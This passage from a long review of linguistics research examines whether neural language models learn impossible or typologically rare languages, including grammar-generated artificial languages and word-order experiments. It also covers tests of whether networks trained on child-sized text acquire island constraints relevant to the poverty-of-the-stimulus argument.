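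Comparing real languages with different word orders doesn't show that networks clearly learn one direction more easily either. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) compares networks trained separately on many languages. With 5 megabytes of text per language, no basic word order had an advantage. With 1,000 megabytes, subject-verb-object languages like English were easiest and subject-object-verb languages like Japanese were hardest, although subject-object-verb is the most common order in the world. Arzt and her co-authors attribute this to better data for languages like English, because the same type of network learns the opposite direction more easily on languages generated from a grammar. This is a good reason to compare an altered language with its own original, as Kallini and her co-authors did, instead of comparing English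 with Japanese.

### Word orders that languages avoid

Some researchers have moved from testing languages that people supposedly can't learn to testing ones that are merely rare, such as a language that puts the verb before its object but "in" after its noun phrase. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) broke five word-order correlations of this kind, one at a time. For example, moving only the prepositions in English gives "Alice sat the corner in". The other four changes affect the order of verbs and objects, auxiliaries and verbs, "is" and what follows it, and nouns and their possessors.

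They altered both English and Japanese in this way. A network biased toward putting "in" first would find the altered English harder to learn but the altered Japanese easier. A network biased toward consistent languages would find both harder. They trained two types of model from scratch, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in blanks, and measured perplexity, preferences on minimal pairs, and scores on general tests of grammar.

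The networks often learned the altered languages more slowly, but on some measures they ended up about as good as networks trained on the originals. In their summary of these results, McInnerney and colleagues name perplexity as one of those measures.

Errors in the altered text may account for part of the delay. A program must find a phrase before moving it, and when it gets the structure wrong, it produces a garbled sentence that belongs to neither language. Xu and her co-authors checked samples by hand and prepared the controls in the same way, for example by removing punctuation. Bowers and Mitchell quote an early version of the paper, in which Xu and her co-authors acknowledged that noise might explain some or all of the findings. In the published version, they still say they cannot fully rule out such confounds.

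Yang and colleagues changed only the word order inside noun phrases, in English, Italian, Chinese and Portuguese. Two of their five orders correspond to "boys five these young" and "young five boys these", which no known language uses as its basic order. Cinque's Minimalist analysis of noun phrases rules out both, while Steedman's categorial grammar, described earlier, allows both. The experiment therefore bears on a disagreement between two exact theories.

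Perplexity did not separate the two unattested orders from the attested ones. All five altered languages had lower perplexity than the real ones, though the differences were significant only in English. Real English usually puts the number before the adjective but also allows "a beautiful five days", while the altered versions use one order everywhere. The original order can't be recovered from the altered text, so the change removes information and makes the text more predictable for any learner.

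Yang and her co-authors then used minimal pairs to measure how often each network gave the higher probability to the order of the language it had learned. In all four languages, networks trained on real text did better than networks trained on either unattested order, as Cinque's analysis would lead one to expect. But in English and Chinese they also did better than networks trained on orders found in other languages, such as "these five boys young". So the test may have rewarded the original order of the language rather than the orders that human languages in general allow.

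### Does size change the answer?

Jia and colleagues compared GPT-2 with much larger models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. The table shows how much higher, in percent, each model's perplexity was on an altered language than on the control.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.12 billion weights) | Llama (3 billion) | Qwen (0.5 billion) | Qwen (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
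| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Every other word first | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Reversal from a random point | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

The gaps are smaller for the larger models, except on the random shuffle, which no learner could master. For the largest model, a marker whose position depends on counting is almost as easy to learn as one next to the verb. Jia and her co-authors conclude that large models can learn impossible languages, much as Chomsky claimed, as long as the alteration preserves the meaning.

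Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The smallest Qwen model has a sixth as many weights as the Llama model, yet its gaps are smaller on every alteration. The gaps also differ much less between the Qwen models with half a billion and 14 billion weights than between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen.

The larger models had also learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and her co-authors trained them further on the altered English, so they already had the vocabulary and grammar of English and only had to learn the alteration. Their earlier training text may also have included some of the test material, since BabyLM draws on public sources such as old books and a simplified Wikipedia.

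Jia and her co-authors say that larger models rely less on syntax and more on meaning. Their evidence is that disabling a single layer, or adding noise to it, raises perplexity less in a large model than in a small one. But a large model has more layers, so damaging one of them would raise perplexity less regardless of what the layers do.

They also report that a different training procedure lowered the perplexity of a Llama model on the altered languages by 4 to 7 per cent. Under that procedure, the language with a marker four tokens after the verb became easier than the control, with a perplexity of 5.02 against 5.32, but the control was trained with the ordinary procedure. A gap of a few per cent can therefore come from the training procedure as well as from the language.

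The larger models were in much the same position as the Italian adults in Tettamanti's brain-scanning experiment, who, unlike a child learning a first language, already had a language when they learned a counting rule. Jia and her co-authors did not train networks of several sizes from scratch on the same altered text, which would be necessary to measure the effect of size alone.

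## What do tests with grammar-generated languages show?

An experimenter can write an exact grammar, have a program generate sentences from it, change one property of the grammar, generate a second set, and train a network on each set. Experiments that alter English, by contrast, start from text whose full grammar nobody has written down.

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, generated languages from a context-free grammar with six "switches". Each switch reverses the order of the parts in certain phrases, so that, for example, the verb comes after its object instead of before it. The six switches give 64 languages that have the same words and differ only in their switch settings.

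A grammar defines which sentences are possible, but not how often people say them. To generate a training text, researchers have to add frequencies themselves. White and Cotterell did this by attaching a probability to each rule.

### What the method gains and loses

Sentences generated from a grammar come with their correct structure, which avoids the parsing errors that sometimes occur when a program alters real text. The experimenter also knows the probability of every sentence and can in principle calculate the lowest perplexity any learner could reach. Comparing a network's perplexity with that minimum would show whether the network has trouble learning the language or the language is just less predictable. *Transparency at the Source* notes that the process that produced the original text is unknown, so this minimum cannot be calculated for altered text.

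However, the generated sentences are meaningless. One sentence in the experiments below is "fluffy soft and intelligent mango ga controls owl o", where "ga" marks the subject and "o" the object. Meaning therefore can't help a network guess the next word, as it does in real text. The languages in these experiments also have no agreement between subject and verb, and every word belongs to exactly one category, so no word is ambiguous in the way that "barks" is. A network could do well on such a language and badly on a real one with the same word order, or the reverse.

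### Ninety-six word orders

El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models*, generated artificial languages with a categorial grammar. If the category of "scolded" takes its object on the left instead of the right, verbs follow their objects. Seven switches of this kind set the order of subject, verb and object and the positions of adjectives, relative pronouns, and words like "in" and "that". Seven two-way switches would give 128 languages, but there are only 96 because the order of subject and object is already fixed when they are on opposite sides of the verb.

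| Language | "Carol said that Alice scolded Bill" |
|---|---|
| English-like | Carol ga said that Alice ga scolded Bill o |
| Japanese-like | Carol ga Alice ga Bill o scolded that said |

The program listed every sequence of categories up to ten words long, kept those for which a parser found a derivation, and filled them with random words.

All six basic orders of subject, verb and object occur in real languages, so these experiments can test only whether networks learn common types more easily than rare ones, not whether they distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. For each of the 96 languages, El-Naggar and her co-authors compared the network's perplexity with the share of the world's languages that have the same settings. A negative correlation means that common types are easier to learn.

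The result depended on how long training lasted. After five passes through the data, the correlation was 0.40 for an LSTM (an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary) and 0.25 for a Transformer, so the common types tended to be harder. When training continued until the networks stopped improving, the correlation nearly disappeared for the LSTM (0.05) and became negative for the Transformer (−0.33), so the common types tended to be easier for the Transformer.

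In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025), the same three researchers trained networks on sentences of three to eight words and tested them on longer ones. They also included a simple recurrent network, which is like an LSTM with a cruder memory. The table gives the average perplexity on sentences of 11 to 20 words for languages with each basic word order.

| Basic order | Estimated share of languages | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer |
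|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object, verb | 54% | 92 | 132 | 102 |
| Subject, verb, object | 23% | 93 | 161 | 98 |
| Verb, subject, object | 12% | 109 | 181 | 108 |
| Verb, object, subject | 5% | 114 | 208 | 98 |
| Object, subject, verb | 4% | 95 | 142 | 99 |
| Object, verb, subject | 1% | 118 | 206 | 104 |

Across all 96 languages, the correlation was −0.43 for the simple recurrent network, −0.33 for the LSTM and −0.19 for the Transformer. The Transformer's correlation was not significant. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that limited memory favours the word orders common among people, whose memory is also limited.

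The evidence for this is moderate at best. A correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between languages. The table also shows a clear exception, since object-subject-verb languages are rare but were nearly as easy for the simple recurrent network as the most common type. On new sentences of the length used in training, the ranking of the networks was reversed, with the Transformer matching the world's languages best (−0.28) and the simple recurrent network worst (0.13). No network showed a significant correlation on sentences with one relative clause nested inside another.

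The design also has a flaw that White and Cotterell had avoided. The 96 languages do not have matching sentences, because each permits its own set of category sequences. Some may therefore be less predictable than others for any learner, and the experiments did not measure this.

Children mostly hear short sentences early on, or at least take in the simple ones first. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026), in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, repeated the experiment but presented the three-word sentences first, then the four-word ones, and so on. The match with the world's languages mostly got weaker. For the simple recurrent network, the correlation went from −0.43 to −0.20 on the longest sentences and from −0.17 to 0.21 on sentences of nine or ten words. They conclude that, if this order resembles what children experience, earlier studies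 may have overestimated the match.

### Crossing dependencies and networks with a stack

Categorial grammars can also generate the crossing dependencies of Swiss German, which White and Cotterell's context-free grammar could not. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe added sentences with these dependencies to their languages in *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (October 2026). They kept only two basic orders, subject-object-verb and verb-object-subject, because linguists have found crossing dependencies only in languages with these orders. Five two-way switches gave 32 languages.

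They also tested networks with a built-in stack, the memory that context-free languages require. A network's output rarely gives a definite choice between adding an item to the stack and removing one, so they tried two ways of handling this. One kind of stack tracks many possible histories separately, and in theory a network with it can recognise every context-free language. The other blends all the possibilities into one stack and has no such guarantee. They combined each kind with a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a Transformer, each with about 200,000 weights, and trained every version five times.

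The training sentences had up to eight words and included the simplest crossing pattern, with three nouns and two verbs. Four of the tests used longer crossing patterns that also contained relative clauses. All the networks did poorly on these four tests, with perplexity between 277 and 1,160, compared with about 33 on new sentences of the training length. The theoretically stronger stack did worse on average than the blended one with all three types of network.

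| Network | Average perplexity, all tests | Correlation with frequency, 9–10 words | Correlation with frequency, four crossing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 383 | −0.66 | −0.25 to −0.59 |
| Simple recurrent, blended stack | 286 | −0.58 | −0.39 to −0.62 |
| LSTM | 344 | −0.56 | −0.26 to −0.57 |
| LSTM, blended stack | 482 | −0.60 | −0.48 to −0.56 |
| Transformer | 316 | −0.58 | 0.35 to 0.58 |
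| Transformer, blended stack | 321 | −0.44 | 0.22 to 0.62 |

El-Naggar and colleagues single out the simple recurrent network with a blended stack, which had the lowest perplexity and consistently matched the world's languages. They connect this with the idea that children learn language well partly because their memory is limited. The LSTM with the same stack matched the world's languages about as well but predicted the sentences much worse, so a network could have a human-like bias without predicting well. They also warn that training was unstable, with large differences between runs of the same network on the same language.

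The languages have only two basic orders, so much of each correlation may reflect the difference between them. Subject-object-verb languages are far more common than verb-object-subject ones, so if the first order were easier for a network, that alone would produce a fairly strong negative correlation. For Transformers, the type of network used in present chatbots, the common languages were harder on all four crossing tests.

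These results don't help decide whether categorial grammar is the right theory. Categorial grammar generates every language in the set, so no network was trained on a language that the theory forbids.

### Practising on Minimalist structures

Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, took their inspiration from the Minimalist Program. They did not compare artificial languages with one another. They gave a network a short period of practice on generated sequences before it trained on ordinary English, and measured whether the practice helped. Their generator, MP-STRUCT, builds a sequence in four steps, shown here for a clause like "The dog chases the cat":

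1. **Merge.** It combines an article and a noun to make the subject, does the same for the object, combines the verb with the object, and adds the subject.
2. **Agree.** It makes the subject singular or plural and gives the element that carries tense the same number.
3. **Move.** It copies the subject to a position in front of the tense element and leaves a marker, called a trace, where the subject was. In about one clause in five it also moves a phrase to the front, as in a question.
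4. **Linearisation.** It writes out the tree from the top down as brackets, labels, number features and traces, and removes all the words.

The network therefore receives something like "[ CP C [ TP DP-singular T-singular [ vP trace V DP ] ] ]" instead of "The dog chases the cat". Here CP is the clause, C the complementiser, T the tense element, DP a noun phrase and vP the verb phrase.

Mita and her co-authors trained Pythia-1B, a Transformer with about a billion weights, on these sequences for 500 steps and then on web text for 25,000 steps. They repeated everything three times. In one run, the network with practice needed only 15,755 steps of ordinary training to predict as well as the network without practice did after 25,000. Counting the 500 steps of practice, the saving was

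$$1 - \frac{15{,}755 + 500}{25{,}000} \approx 0.35$$

The average saving was 29 per cent. Leaving out any one of Merge, Agree or Move made the final result worse. Practice on random symbols or on one type of nested bracket gave no saving.

But practice on a language with no connection to linguistics also saved 29 per cent. That language consists of 64 types of bracket, where each type must balance but different types may cross. Practice on the Minimalist sequences also did not improve the network's knowledge of English grammar. After it, the network chose the right sentence in 75.5 per cent of the minimal pairs in BLiMP, against 75.8 per cent without practice and 76.4 per cent after practice on the brackets.

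Next they trained the networks on three altered versions of English, using the methods from *Mission*, and compared the results with ordinary English:

| Altered English | Result |
|---|---|
| Words shuffled within windows of 21 tokens | Harder than English for every network, with or without practice |
| Marker four words after the verb | Easier than English for every network |
| Full reversal | About as easy as English after practice on brackets, but clearly harder after practice on MP-STRUCT |

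The second row is odd, but adding a predictable marker may itself have lowered the average, because the comparison was with ordinary English rather than with English that has the marker right after the verb.

Mita and colleagues see the third row as a sign of a human-like bias, which they attribute to phrases in MP-STRUCT always moving to the left. In Chomsky's theory, however, Merge has no left or right, and word order comes from externalisation. The bias thus comes from the generator's fourth step, which writes every clause in English-like order, with verbs before objects. Since reversed English may well be a possible language, resistance to it could be a bias towards English rather than a human-like one. Mita and colleagues note that they tested only English. Testing the practised network on Japanese, which puts verbs after objects, would help to decide between the two explanations.

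They acknowledge that their generator does not derive its sequences from a formal grammar, so its link to Minimalism is loose. It takes the names of its operations and the general shape of its trees from the theory. But the published procedure builds one simple clause and never puts a clause inside another, so it lacks the unlimited repetition that makes Merge interesting. Its sequences also include labels and traces, whereas a child hears only words, and on current Minimalist accounts Merge itself creates neither labels nor traces. Minimalists would therefore not have had to change the theory if the practice had not helped.

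A simplified version of the generator, which replaced the labels with a few fixed symbols beside each dependency, saved 31 per cent. Mita and her co-authors think the symbols act as landmarks that make it easier for a network to find which earlier element goes with a later one. They add that the symbols enlarge the vocabulary, which could also matter. Both explanations concern how Transformers search their input, and a generator based on a rival theory could include such landmarks too.

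### A theory built into a network

In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) worked with an actual generative theory. They gave a network the biases the theory describes and observed how it learned, rather than testing whether a network already had those biases.

The artificial languages were based on the Optimality Theory account of syllables, with the three constraints described earlier and a fourth, that syllables do not end with a consonant. The 24 ways of ranking these constraints produce only eight different patterns. Each language combined one pattern with a few consonants and vowels. In one language, which forbids final consonants and adds a sound rather than dropping one, "un" becomes "u-ne".

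The technique, called meta-learning, looks for good starting weights:

1. Make a copy of the network and train it on 100 examples from one language.
2. Test the copy on 100 new examples from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better, and discard the copy.
4. Repeat with other languages, from a set of 20,000.

On languages that were not in the set, the prepared network reached 98.8 per cent accuracy after 100 examples, while a network with random starting weights reached 6.5 per cent. The prepared network had also learned some of the theory's implications. For example, the theory implies that a language that adds a consonant before "an" also adds one before "a", and the network usually generalised this way without having been given a case.

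They then tested languages that the theory rules out, in which the ranking of the constraints changed with the shape of the word. The prepared network needed 97 times as many examples to learn these as to learn languages with one ranking, while the unprepared network needed 3.6 times as many. Yet the prepared network did learn them, and from fewer examples than the unprepared one. Good starting weights make some languages faster to learn, but further training can still change the weights to fit others.

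In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) concludes that what is impossible under the theory became improbable in the network. He suggests that either the network mixes a generative theory with the graded learning that rival linguists emphasise, or the theory is an idealised description of a graded system. A defender of strict impossibility can reject both readings and say that the technique failed to build in the theory's limits. If so, a network needs more than the right starting weights to embody such a theory, and nobody has shown that the human brain has whatever else is needed.

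If a network prepared with a theory can still learn the languages that theory forbids, a network's eventual success on such a language doesn't show that the network has no bias against it. One also has to measure how much data the network needed.

The networks saw words of up to five sounds during meta-learning, and their accuracy fell to 59 per cent when they had to extend a pattern to words of six. Optimality Theory applies to words of any length, so the networks had acquired only part of it.

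### Which theories have become training languages

Researchers have trained neural networks on languages defined by context-free grammars, categorial grammars and an Optimality Theory account of syllables. McCoy reports that he and Tom Griffiths have since used meta-learning to give language models biases for some formal mechanisms of syntax.

For other exact theories, researchers have mostly used networks in the opposite direction, to get from real sentences to structures. *End-to-end Graph-based TAG Parsing with Neural Networks* (2018) describes a network that assigns tree-adjoining analyses to text, and *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (2023) does something similar for Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar.

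Nobody seems to have trained a neural language model on sentences generated by one of Stabler's Minimalist Grammars. Researchers have written programs that work out a lexicon from examples, including one in *Reinforcement learning of minimalist grammars* (2020) that learns from utterances paired with their meanings. In *Different Ways to Forget* (2024), Chesi, Bressan and colleagues trained a network with Minimalist-inspired gates, but on ordinary English. *From Recursion to Incrementality* reports that a later version did better than an LSTM and a Transformer trained on the same child-sized dataset, but still scored well below adults in English and seven-year-olds in Italian.

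The experiment would not be hard to set up. *Grammar Induction for Minimalist Grammars using Variational Bayesian Inference* (2017) already attaches probabilities to the entries of a Minimalist lexicon, which is what a generator needs. The hard part is choosing the languages to compare. They can't be separated by whether they belong to the class, because if the class includes English, it also includes reversed English and English with late endings. An experimenter would have to compare languages that differ in something finer, such as the size of the smallest lexicon that generates them or whether their grammars obey Graf's conjecture about categories. Minimalists would first have to agree that the chosen difference matters to their theory.

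## Do trained networks obey the limits on movement that syntacticians describe?

Some researchers test whether networks trained on ordinary English obey the limits on movement that syntacticians have described, especially islands. Generative linguists have long treated these limits as some of the best evidence for Universal Grammar, because children come to obey them without seeming to learn them from what they hear.

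### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

English speakers reject "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and experimenters have found that children are sensitive to some islands from about age three. Yet from what they hear, children could reasonably conclude that a question word can move out of any part of a sentence. They hear many questions in which a question word has moved, sometimes a long way, as in "Who does Carol think Alice scolds?" Nothing they hear would contradict the conclusion, because parents don't list the questions that English lacks.

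Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from cases like this. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, set it out in five steps, roughly as follows:

1. Children learn their language either by general methods that would work on any kind of pattern, or with the help of biases specific to language.
2. What they hear fits many different generalisations.
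3. They reliably arrive at the right one.
4. No general method of learning favours the right generalisation over the others.
5. Children therefore have biases specific to language.

If a network with no built-in grammar learns island constraints from the language a child might hear, step 4 is false and the conclusion no longer follows. Children might still have inborn constraints, but this argument would not show it. A network's failure to learn island constraints would be weaker evidence for step 4, since a better learner might have succeeded.

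In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024), Lan, Chemla and Katzir say the ideal test would take a powerful learner with no bias towards the pattern, train it on what a child receives, and then inspect what it had learned. Tests on neural networks differ from this ideal in all three respects. Nobody knows exactly what biases the networks have, though Lan and his co-authors think any relevant ones probably help, since engineers developed these networks to do well on language. Their training text lacks tone of voice and surroundings. And the networks give probabilities, which are not the same as judgements of grammaticality.

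The amount of text matters most. Both teams assume that a child hears about 30,000 words a day, or 11 million a year.

| Network | Words or word pieces in training | Equivalent in a child's input |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and Transformer, speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| LSTM and Transformer, Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| LSTM, news | Nearly a billion | 80 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
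| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-j | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

Wilcox and his co-authors tested the Wikipedia LSTM, the news LSTM, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Lan and his co-authors tested everything in the table except the news LSTM.

### Fillers, gaps and surprisal

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the question word "what" is a filler, and the empty place after "devoured" is a gap. Linguists call the link between them a filler-gap dependency. Neither can occur without the other, so replacing "what" with "that" or putting "the gazelle" into the gap makes the sentence ungrammatical.

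Wilcox and colleagues turned this into a two-by-two design, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. They measured surprisal at the first point in the sentence where the gap, or its absence, becomes visible. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | After "I know what" | After "I know that" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap: "the lion devoured **yesterday**" | 7 bits | 12 bits | −5 |
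| No gap: "the lion devoured **the gazelle** yesterday" | 11 bits | 9 bits | +2 |

The filler makes the gap less surprising and the object more surprising, as it should. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives a score of 2 − (−5) = 7 bits. Each difference compares the same words in two contexts, so the rarity of "gazelle" doesn't affect the score. The effect is usually smaller in the second row because a sentence with "what" and an object may still have a gap later.

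A relative clause is an island, meaning that no filler outside it can go with a gap inside it. The filler should therefore make no difference in "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured yesterday", where the gap is inside a relative clause. If the two differences shrink to −0.5 and +0.5, the score is 1 bit, 6 bits lower than before.

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, a 2018 study with the same kind of test, also accepts a reduced score inside islands, rather than the zero that a strict test would require. People do not always reject gaps in islands outright, and readers still expect such gaps a little.

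### Seven kinds of island

Wilcox and his co-authors first checked whether the networks had learned the basic dependency. All four had, but a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four had not. When "who" was buried in a clause inside the subject, it had much less effect on gaps outside that clause, so the networks were not simply expecting a gap after every question word. The dependency weakened with depth but survived when the filler and the gap were up to five clauses apart. Such sentences are rare. A collection of about 100,000 sentences from recordings of children and the people around them contains nine with four layers of embedding.

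Next came the islands.

| Island | Example of a violation | Networks that showed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct | I know what the patron got mad after the librarian misplaced | All four |
| Complex noun phrase | I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday | All four |
| Coordination | I know what the man bought the painting and at the antique shop | All four |
| Embedded question | I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday | All four |
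| Left branch | I know how expensive you bought car last week | All but GPT-2 |
| Subject | I know who the painting by fetched a high price | All but the Wikipedia LSTM |
| Clause as subject | I know who for the seniors to defeat will be trivial | News LSTM and GPT-3 |

That makes 24 significant results out of 28. But a network might also lose information about the filler because an island is complicated. To check this, the experimenters used a second dependency that islands do not block. "The baroness said they liked the attendant who brushed her hair" is natural, and after "baroness" a network should give "her" a higher probability than "his". This difference persisted inside the islands, so the networks had not lost all information about the earlier words.

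Wilcox and colleagues call their results a strong refutation of the poverty argument for islands. The Wikipedia LSTM's result matters most, because only that network, of the four, had a child-sized training text. It showed five of the seven effects. The news LSTM showed all seven with less text than GPT-2 or GPT-3, so the amount of text was not decisive among these networks. But the Wikipedia LSTM's eight years' worth of text is more than a three-year-old has heard, and encyclopaedia articles for adults differ a good deal from what children hear.

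### Gaps that rescue other gaps

Some gaps inside islands are acceptable if the sentence has another gap elsewhere. Lan and colleagues tested two such cases:

- **Parasitic gaps.** "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is bad, because "who" belongs inside the subject. Remove "you", so that "who" is also the person annoyed, and the sentence becomes acceptable.
- **Across-the-board movement.** "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is bad, because "who" belongs to only one of the two joined phrases. Again, removing "you" repairs it.

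A learner that knows only a ban on gaps in subjects would get the first case wrong. The experimenters generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and scored each network with two tests. In the direct test, a network passes if it assigns a higher probability to "soon" than to "you" after "annoy". The second test controls for a network's general preference for objects and measures only whether the filler shifts its preference towards the gap.

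For example, suppose a network assigns "you" 5 bits of surprisal and "soon" 11 after "who", but 4 and 14 after "that". It fails the direct test, because "you" is less surprising than "soon" after "who". But it passes the second test, because the difference between the two words is 6 bits after "who" and 10 after "that".

On the direct test, GPT-3 got 40.9 per cent of the parasitic gaps and 71.6 per cent of the across-the-board sentences right. No other network scored above 18.1 per cent on parasitic gaps or 30.1 per cent on across-the-board sentences. On the second test, only GPT-3 and GPT-j did convincingly well, and both had trained on the equivalent of more than a hundred human lifetimes of language.

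To find out whether the networks or their training text caused the failures, Lan and his co-authors retrained the Wikipedia Transformer after adding 200 generated sentences to its training text. Some of these sentences had double gaps, and the rest had neither a filler nor a gap.

| Wikipedia Transformer | Parasitic gaps, direct | Parasitic gaps, second test | Across the board, direct | Across the board, second test |
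|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 14.4% | 13.7% | 56.7% |
| With added sentences | 5.3% | 65.5% | 35.8% | 97.2% |

They tentatively conclude that the network could have learned the pattern, but that ordinary text contains too little evidence for it. This supports step 4 of the poverty argument.

A network that ignored the filler should score about 50 per cent, so 14.4 per cent is strikingly low. This is probably because the network had already matched "who" with the gap after "talking to" and so predicted an object after "annoy". Predicting only one gap per filler is right for nearly every other English sentence.

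The retraining is the weaker half of the case. The team trained one network once, and the added sentences began with the same "I know who John" as many test sentences, though the rest was simpler, so the network may have learned something about that frame. The retraining also took at most a hundred examples of each construction in eight years' worth of text, or about one a month, so the argument now depends on whether children hear even that many.

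Neither team has refuted the other's measurements. The networks learned several islands but missed the exceptions, so step 4 may be false for the general ban and true for the full pattern that adults know. Wilcox and his co-authors limited their conclusion to the structures they had tested. Defenders of the poverty argument now rely on a rarer set of facts instead of islands themselves. How much text a network should fairly get to learn those facts depends on the age at which children master them, which the experiment did not measure.

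### Training on a child's share of words

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested several such cases under the same conditions. They assembled training texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, since estimates of how many words a child has heard by the age of five run from 6 to 60 million. Transcribed speech made up about three quarters of each of the three smaller texts. Their test has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine constructions.

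They also removed from the three smaller texts every sentence they classed as direct evidence for the constructions. For yes-or-no questions, these are sentences like "Will the man who did read the book leave?", which show that the verb of the main clause is the one that moves. These sentences made up about 0.2 per cent of the original text. Children would then have to learn the rule from indirect evidence.

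| Learner and construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million (nothing removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, islands | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% |
| LSTM, islands | 75% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| Four-word predictor, islands | 58% | 61% | 61% | 64% |
| Transformer, yes-or-no questions | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% |

So the networks learned something about islands from ten million words, less than a child hears in a year on the estimate above. But a model that uses only the previous four words also beat chance, so some of the pairs can be solved without any knowledge of structure. For example, the ungrammatical "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" contains the odd sequence "helped like". The two-by-two design guards against this better than comparing whole sentences does. Yang and colleagues note that Chang and colleagues (2025), using a stricter test, found that networks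 trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn adjunct islands or islands made of embedded questions.

The results for yes-or-no questions, the textbook case of structure dependence, are more surprising. Transformers trained on a child-sized amount of text scored barely above chance, and restoring the direct evidence to that text made no consistent difference. GPT-2, trained on far more text, reached 79 per cent on these pairs and 95 per cent on islands, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on all nine constructions. The pattern is therefore learnable from text in principle, but these networks need far more text than children do.

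Earlier studies of children suggest a steeper curve. The children's accuracy on islands formed by complex noun phrases rose from 55 per cent at ages three to four to 93 per cent at four to five, and on yes-or-no questions from 38 to 80 per cent over roughly the same years. These children answered questions or acted out sentences, so their scores can't be compared directly with the networks'.

In a further experiment, Yang and her co-authors tried to close the gap by giving small Transformers a bias before or during training on the ten-million-word text. They trained one network on nested and crossing brackets, trained another to direct its attention according to the parsed structure of each sentence, and gave a third a short memory that grew with training. The network trained on parsed sentences did best on general tests of grammar and improved on yes-or-no questions, but not on islands.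 Combining the brackets with the short memory improved results on islands. A bias towards syntactic trees was therefore not enough to produce island constraints, at least when the trees linked words and did not contain the phrases that Merge builds.

### Does one mechanism serve all gaps?

Besides questions, English has other constructions with gaps, including topicalisation ("These snacks, Mary bought today") and clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today"). Both also obey island constraints. For example, the cleft "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that carried today" is bad. If a learner treats all of these constructions as a single phenomenon, it needs to learn the limits only once, from the most common one. Otherwise it needs enough examples of each to learn them separately.

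In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) added clefts to the training text of the Wikipedia LSTM in one experiment and topicalised sentences in another, then tested whether the network improved on other constructions. They found that it relied on superficial properties of the input and did not form a shared generalisation across constructions.

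Other researchers have looked inside the networks. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used a method called distributed alignment search on a GPT-2 small network trained on the 100 million words of BabyLM. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on a sentence with a filler ("What did the doctor like") and on one without ("Did the doctor like"), and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the same word in each.
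2. Search for one direction in the space of such states that carries the information "there is a filler".
3. Change the second state along that direction only, so that it matches the first, and leave the rest alone.
4. Check whether the network now predicts a question mark, as after a gap, instead of "him".

If a direction found with questions also works on topicalised sentences, the two constructions share a representation. Boguraev and colleagues (2025) found such sharing across seven constructions in a network with 6.9 billion weights. Desai and Nair later found signs of it with BabyLM, but the shared representation varied with the words and the construction. Their network also needed much more input than children, who show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at about eighteen months.

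This need not conflict with the result of Howitt and her co-authors. They tested an older type of network, and a network may record the presence of a filler in one place for several constructions while learning separately where each construction allows a gap.

*Causal Drawbridges*, by Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), looks at how the mechanism switches off in islands of coordination, some of which are worse than others. People dislike "I know what she hates art and loves" but accept "I know what she looked down and saw". An earlier team had collected ratings of 46 such joined verb phrases from 442 people. Boguraev and Mahowald could use 33 of them, and computed the two-by-two score for each in 25 networks with 70 million to 9 billion weights. The correlation between a network's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80.

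They then took three of the networks and found the direction that carries the filler in ordinary embedded questions. Changing a network's state along that direction affected its predictions for the joined verb phrases, and the effect was larger where the network accepted the gap more readily. So the networks use the ordinary mechanism in these sentences and block it to varying degrees. By training on the best and worst phrases, they also found directions that control the blocking and that predicted the networks' behaviour on phrases in between. A search of other text along these directions suggested that the networks represent "and" differently when it relates two events, as in "looked down and saw", than when it only lists them.

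That last idea is a new hypothesis about English that experimenters could test on people. The study provides little evidence about the poverty of the stimulus argument, because networks like these were trained on far more language than any child encounters.

### Innateness and the choice between theories

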